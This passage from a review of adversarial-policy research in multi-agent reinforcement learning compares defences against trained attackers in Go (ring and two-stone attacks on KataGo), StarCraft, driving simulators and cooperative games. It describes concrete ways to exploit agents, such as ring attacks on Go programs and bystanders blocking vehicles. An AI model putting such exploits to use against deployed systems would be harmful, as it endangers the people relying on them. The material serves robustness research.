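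None of these drivers has to recognise a car in a camera image. A real system can overlook a vehicle in glare or misjudge its speed, which would give an attacker more ways to cause harm. However, simulated drivers may be easier to defeat in some respects, because a real car usually has emergency braking that works independently of its main driving policy. The same attack could therefore do more or less damage on a real road.

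Simplified motion creates similar uncertainty. A model that ignores tyre grip may let an attacking car swerve more sharply than a real one could, but it may also let the victim escape in ways that would make a real car skid. Zhang and colleagues list Highway-env's simple motion and missing sensors among the main limitations of their study and plan to move to a more detailed simulator. Peng and colleagues call their driving tests "semi-realistic".

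Other road users are the hardest part to simulate. Human drivers may sound the horn, keep away from a car that behaves strangely or call the police. They can also panic and cause a crash that a simulator with simple traffic rules would not produce.

The test of ADV-0 on recorded scenes comes closest to real danger among these studies, because the scenes contain near-collisions, hard braking or rare movements. In traffic that responded to the driver, drivers trained with ADV-0 had a near miss in 63.5% of journeys, compared with 89.5% for drivers trained only on recorded traffic. A near miss means coming within half a metre of another car, or within a second of hitting it, without a collision. A driver could therefore reduce its near misses by crashing more often, and the results for these scenes don't include crash rates. But the ADV-0 drivers also kept more time between themselves and a possible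 collision, 0.99 seconds at the closest point compared with 0.59, so they probably drove more safely.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* tests its drivers on real dangerous scenes, but only in the MetaDrive simulator. The other four studies also report only simulations. Small wheeled robots like those that Li and colleagues used would be a cheaper way than full-size cars to begin physical tests of neutral attackers. A few robots could try to reach a destination while others try to delay them without contact. This would reveal little about human drivers, but it would show whether the attack still works with real sensors and imperfect movement.

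## Defences and what adversarial training achieves

Adversarial training lets a victim practise against agents that have learned to beat it. To pass a fair test, the victim must beat the adversary it practised against and withstand a new one trained against its improved policy.

Gleave and colleagues trained two copies of the runner in You Shall Not Pass. One trained only against the adversary that had beaten the runner. The other faced either that adversary or an ordinary blocker, chosen at random at the start of each episode. Both kinds of training cut the adversary's win rate from about 87% to about 10%.

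The first copy lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. The second lost much less of that ability, although the ordinary blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner may have relied on cues that help against normal opponents but that an adversary can easily manipulate. Giving up those cues would make the runner less vulnerable to attack but slightly worse at the ordinary game.

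Both copies failed the second part of the test, because new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had. The first adversary made the runner fall without touching it, while the new ones lay flat on the ground and tripped it. The training seems to have protected the runner against confusion but not against obstruction. The new adversaries also beat the original runner, so the training probably didn't create this weakness.

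### Three defences for KataGo

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) test defences in Go because it should be one of the easier settings for building a robust agent. Go programs play far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and in a zero-sum game playing well does not fundamentally conflict with resisting attack. The researchers wanted a program that makes no mistakes a human could easily correct and that no adversary trained with little compute can reliably beat.

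After the discovery of the ring attack, KataGo's developer introduced the first defence by starting a small share of training games from positions that contain such rings. The share was 0.08% in December 2022 and later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. But when Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary further against the December 2023 network, the adversary learned a new version of the ring attack and won 65% of games at 4,096 visits.

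Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. The adversary steers KataGo into giving away two stones for no reason. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but doing so would repeat an earlier whole-board position, which the rules forbid. One of the adversary's groups that had looked dead therefore survives. The adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, a search level at which the researchers estimate KataGo is still superhuman. Training the adversary took 6% as much computation as training KataGo. The attack did worse than the ring attacks when KataGo searched more.

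KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training games in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which builds a larger, longer ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 network.

The second defence alternated between training the victim and training the adversary for nine rounds. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and the adversary then trained against the improved victim. With a modest amount of search, each victim usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones. The last adversary in the series still won 42% of games against the final victim at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, which never met the intermediate victims, won 81% at 512 visits after using less than 5% of the victim's computation.

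The third defence used a different kind of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network may learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large rings. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of the best humans when it uses 32,768 visits, but it also lost to a ring attack.

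| Defence | New attack | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring and gift positions in training (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Ring, separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Ring, separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
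| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The original ring adversary won 97% of games against an undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits, while the separate adversary won only 4% against the nine-round victim with the same amount of search. But a low win rate for one adversary is weak evidence of how another will do. The last adversary in the series did far better against the same victim, even though the victim searched 16 times as much.

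The main difficulty seems to be that KataGo doesn't generalise from one ring to another. The attacks differ in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. Humans handle all of these about equally easily, but the network has to learn many of them separately. Finding a new attack also takes much more computation than learning to stop a known one. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the victims.

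Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since the transformer has it too. They suggest trying methods that train against a population of strategies or aim directly at an equilibrium, and letting victims keep learning while attackers probe them. The newest KataGo network in their tests dates from May 2024, so the results don't show how well later versions resist attack.

### Retraining and rotating a team

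Ma and colleagues tried three defences for the predators in their pursuit games. They first retrained the predators against the escaping prey for five rounds, but this did not stop the attack. They explain that retraining is not guaranteed to bring a team closer to an equilibrium.

A simpler explanation may be that some of the loss is unavoidable for any team of slower predators, in which case no amount of training can recover it. In a more extreme case, Kujur (2026) found in *When Actions Disappear* that poker agents did not recover with further training under an attack that removed some of their legal moves.

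Ma and colleagues also kept adjusting the predators' policy during deployment to prevent the prey from adapting to one fixed team. This fine-tuning had little effect. They conclude that the policies before and after fine-tuning were too similar.

Their third defence was an ensemble, in which the defender prepares several policies and chooses among them. They measured the change in the attack's effectiveness, where −100% means the attack fails completely. When the attacker could train against every policy in the ensemble, effectiveness changed by less than 0.3% in all 30 test conditions. When the attacker could train against only a third of the policies, effectiveness fell in 26 conditions, by up to 43%, and rose slightly in the other four, for an average fall of about 13%.

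The two-lane example shows that an ensemble needs policies with different weaknesses. One policy always goes left and another always goes right, and a bystander can defeat either every time. If the defender secretly picks one at random for each episode, the pair acts as the even mix, which guarantees 50%. Ten policies that all go left would be no better than one. Ma and colleagues' result with full access suggests that their policies shared a weakness, which is likely if running to the edge works against any slow predator. Ma and colleagues recommend using more varied policies and regularly replacing the ones in use.

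Another defence is to train agents against varied attackers. *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced ROMANCE, a method that trains a StarCraft team against a changing collection of attackers. Each attacker can override team members' actions only a fixed number of times per battle. It chooses which member to attack and when, and that member then takes the action with the lowest Q-value.

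Without the limit, the attacker could ruin every battle and the team would learn nothing. The limit also forces the attacker to save its interventions for moments when they do the most harm. Yuan and colleagues add a penalty that discourages the attacker from using all its interventions at the start.

ROMANCE keeps an archive of attackers, scored on how much harm they do and how differently they behave. The team trains against a selection from the archive, and the attackers then train against the improved team. New attackers enter the archive if they are strong or unusual enough. This is meant to stop the team from specialising against one attacker or forgetting how to handle earlier ones.

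On several SMAC maps, the resulting teams were at least as robust as teams trained with other methods, including when the number of attacks differed from the number in training. However, these attackers directly replace a teammate's actions, so a team that learns to cope with a member's occasional bad move may still not know how to respond to an agent outside the team that gets in its way.

### Retraining against neutral agents

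Peng and colleagues retrained a StarCraft team against three neutral attackers with fixed policies. The team's win rate under attack rose from 0% to 80%, but its win rate without attack fell from 95% to 35%. The paper gives the map as MMM in the text but as 6h_vs_8z in the table's caption. MMM seems more likely, because the win rates before retraining are close to those for MMM in the main results, which are 96% without attack and 0% under it.

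Oddly, the team won more often with these three attackers present than without them, apparently because it had learned to fight around them and could no longer fight well in their absence. Similarly, the humanoid runner that trained only against its adversary became worse against its ordinary opponent. Mixing normal episodes into the runner's training largely fixed this, but Peng and colleagues did not try it with the team.

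Which team is better depends on how common attacks are. If a share q of battles involves these attackers, the original team wins 0.95(1 − q) of its battles on average and the retrained team wins 0.35 + 0.45q. The retrained team does better once attackers appear in more than about 43% of battles, so a developer who expects attacks to be rare would keep the original.

The comparison changes if the attacker can choose what to do, because it could then beat the retrained team 65% of the time by behaving as the neutral units did in the test without attack. This is still better for the defender than losing every battle. Peng and colleagues did not train new attackers against the retrained team, so its worst-case win rate could be anywhere from 0% to 35%. They also say that the retraining did not converge, so the 80% and 35% figures may describe a policy that was still changing.

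### Two published defences

Peng and colleagues also tested two defences from other researchers. CAMP (2025) aims to make a policy provably robust to changes in what it observes. PATROL (2023) trains the victim specifically against adversarial policies. Its designers include Guo and Wu, who had earlier developed such attacks.

| Defence and task | Success without attack, before and after | Success under attack, before and after |
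|---|---|---|
| Retraining, three neutral attackers | 95% → 35% | 0% → 80% |
| CAMP, intersection | 72% → 82% | 28% → 44% |
| CAMP, marine duel (1m) | 100% → 100% | 4% → 6% |
| PATROL, marine duel (1m) | 100% → 98% | 4% → 82% |
| PATROL, marine duel, after the attackers retrained | 100% → 98% | 4% → 38% |

CAMP hardly helped in the duel, which is unsurprising because a bystander can block a marine's path without altering what the marine observes. At the intersection, success rose with or without an attack, so the car with CAMP may simply have driven better. Peng and colleagues state that CAMP cannot affect such attacks, which fits the duel better than the intersection.

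PATROL did much better, raising the marine's win rate under attack from 4% to 82% while lowering its win rate in ordinary duels by two percentage points. Peng and colleagues discount this result because the defender had to know the attacker in advance. When they also retrained the attackers after a change in "adversarial density", which presumably means the number of attackers, the win rate fell to 38%. They describe this as a collapse, although 38% is more than nine times the undefended rate.

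PATROL treats the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which the victim, as leader, commits to a policy and the attacker, as follower, then chooses the best reply. Ma and colleagues describe PATROL's aim as bringing the victim closer to a Nash equilibrium. This aim fits the Stackelberg setup because, in a finite two-player zero-sum game, the leader's best commitment is the policy with the best worst case, which is also a Nash equilibrium policy. In the two-lane example, the victim could announce that it will pick each lane half the time, and the bystander would gain nothing because it still couldn't predict the next choice.

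A guarantee of this kind applies only to the game the defender calculated it for. With three lanes and one bystander, a victim that picks each lane equally often succeeds two-thirds of the time. A second bystander reduces this to one-third, even though the victim still plays as well as possible. If Peng and colleagues did add attackers, some of the fall from 82% to 38% may have the same cause. To find out, they would have to rerun PATROL with the new number of attackers.

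Peng and colleagues argue that PATROL is unsuitable against neutral agents because it relies on a two-player zero-sum game. The harder problem is extending the method to several victims and attackers that each see only part of the map. The zero-sum requirement matters less, because the attack itself makes the contest zero-sum.

They conclude more broadly that no existing method can detect or defend against their attack. They tested one round of retraining against fixed attackers and two published defences, one of which targets a different kind of attack. They didn't test ensembles, repeated retraining or detectors. They rule out existing detectors by arguing that these only recognise altered observations, which is plausible but doesn't show that a new detector would fail. The experiments support only the narrower conclusion that simple retraining has a major drawback and that PATROL protects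 less well when the attackers change.

### Letting the attacker learn faster

Liu and colleagues designed a defence to address the cycles that can occur when attacker and victim learn together. In their method, the attacker learns much faster than the victim. In the exact version, the attacker finds its best attack on the current victim, and the victim then takes one small step to improve against that attack. In the version that needs less computation, both take one step at a time, but the attacker's steps are much larger.

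The two-lane example shows why the difference in speed matters. A victim that goes left 90% of the time faces a bystander that blocks the left lane. If the victim fully adapts, it always goes right, and the bystander then beats it every time. If it instead lowers its probability of going left by one percentage point per round, it reaches 50% after 40 rounds. From then on, whenever it drifts to one side, the bystander blocks that lane and pushes it back, so the victim's guaranteed success stays within about one point of the best possible 50%.

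Liu and colleagues prove that this works in general under certain conditions. By the definition of exploitability used earlier, their theorem states that after T updates

(1/T) Σ exploitability(πₜ) ≤ δ

where πₜ is the victim's policy after update t and δ is any margin the developer chooses. For example, if the best guaranteed win rate is 60% and δ is five percentage points, the policies produced during training guarantee at least 55% on average. The result is an average over the whole of training, so the method picks one of these policies at random at the end.

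The number of updates grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but it can still be very large. In the exact version, halving δ quadruples the bound on the number of updates. In the version that needs less computation, halving δ also divides the attacker's step size by 16 and the victim's by 256.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Both players store a separate probability for every action in every state. A neural network doesn't do this, because changing its weights to improve one state also affects others.
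- The players see the full state. In SMAC, each unit sees only its surroundings.
- Episodes start in a wide enough range of states. The bound depends on how often play visits a state compared with how often episodes begin there. If play reaches a state where no episode begins, this ratio is infinite and the bound says nothing. In the original SMAC battles, the units always start in the same positions.
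- The developer knows how much control the attacker has. In Liu and colleagues' model, the attacker controls the other agent's action with a fixed probability at each step, called the attack budget, and the agent otherwise behaves normally.
- There is one attacker, although it may control several agents. Liu and colleagues leave attackers with separate aims for future work.

Even if all these conditions hold, the theorem promises only the best policy available, which may still lose most of its battles.

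Liu and colleagues prove that when each step's reward is between 0 and 1, an attack budget of ε can change the victim's return by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². But if the attacker controls 1% of steps (ε = 0.01) and γ is 0.99, this limit is 200, while the highest possible return is 100. The formula is therefore no use for certifying a long task, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may be loose when γ is close to 1.

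Liu and colleagues tested the method on a small poker game and on simulated sumo. In poker, where a computer can find the best attack exactly, the version that does so produced the least exploitable victims. The version that needs less computation came close when the attacker learned sufficiently faster than the victim. In sumo, the victim's results settled quickly under the new method but kept oscillating when both players learned at the same speed. Liu and colleagues then trained new attackers against the finished victims. These attackers did worse against victims from the new method than against victims from equal-speed training, self-play or fictitious play, which trains against an average of past opponents. The sumo victims used neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover, so the method can help even where it isn't proven to work.

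### When the adversary sabotages its own task

The defences so far assume that the adversary gains when the victim fails. In a cooperative game, the two share a reward, so an adversary trained to hurt the victim learns to ruin the task for both. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*.

In one example, two players each choose an action. Both get 1 if their actions match and 0 if they don't, but the second player also has a third action that gives both of them −1 whatever the first player does. An adversary in the second position always picks the third action, so the first player learns nothing about how to be a better partner.

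Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the adversary to be rational, which means its policy must be a best response to at least one partner it could have. The third action is never a best response, so the adversary can't use it. It can still refuse to match the victim's usual action, because that would be sensible with a different partner. The victim then learns to mix its two actions equally, which guarantees an average of 0.5 against any rational partner. In a zero-sum game, the requirement changes nothing, because the most harmful attack on a victim is already a best response to that victim.

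Their algorithm, Rational Policy Gradient, enforces this with an extra agent called a manipulator. Training goes as follows:

1. The adversary plays the game with the manipulator instead of the victim, and learns to earn as much reward as it can for itself.
2. The program pairs the updated adversary with the victim and measures the victim's score.
3. The manipulator changes its own behaviour so that the adversary's next lessons will lower that score. To do this, the algorithm calculates how the manipulator's actions affect the adversary's learning.
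4. The adversary takes another step towards playing well with the manipulator, and the process repeats.

The adversary thus never receives a reward for harming the victim. It learns a sensible way to play with one partner, and the manipulator selects that way of playing because it clashes with the victim's habits. The adversary also spends a small part of its training cooperating with the victim, so that it doesn't fail just because the victim is unfamiliar. The program discards the manipulator after training.

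One test used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup. A pair trained through self-play scored 240 in a small kitchen. An adversary trained with the new algorithm cut the score to 4.6 without deliberately blocking the victim. The cooks can move around each other in either direction if both use the same one, but the victim expected both to go clockwise and the adversary had learned to go anticlockwise.

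The algorithm also improved training. The next table comes from a game in which two players collect coins and earn a point when they show each other the same colour. Lauffer and colleagues hid the players' positions from each other and attacked each trained victim with three adversaries. The ordinary adversary minimises the victim's reward without restriction. The other two are rational adversaries. One lowers the victim's reward, and the other raises its regret, measured here against another player that learns to work with the same adversary.

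| How the victim trained | Ordinary adversary | Rational, lowers reward | Rational, raises regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training with rational adversaries | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Regret-based training with rational adversaries | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Ordinary adversarial training produced a useless player, because the adversary it trained against never cooperated. Training with rational adversaries produced players that did well against both rational attacks. The self-play victim looked almost perfect against the first rational adversary but did very badly against the second, which shows the danger of relying on one test.

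Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that their method always finds a rational adversary. The calculation in step 3 is noisy and needs large batches of games. In one application, the manipulators made training about three times slower. Lauffer and colleagues evaluated the method only in two-player games.

The more basic limit is that a real attacker doesn't have to be rational in this sense. Every victim in the table scored 0 against the ordinary adversary, which collected no coins. A developer who expects both unfamiliar partners with reasonable aims and deliberate harm needs to train the victim against rational adversaries for the first and use Liu and colleagues' method for the second.

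Self-sabotage matters less with neutral agents, because a bystander can usually refuse to cooperate without making the victim's task impossible. Rational bystanders could also be useful in training. On a road, they might be cars that drive in ways that are sensible in some kind of traffic but clash with the victim's habits. Unlike ordinary adversaries, they would get no reward for blocking every lane.
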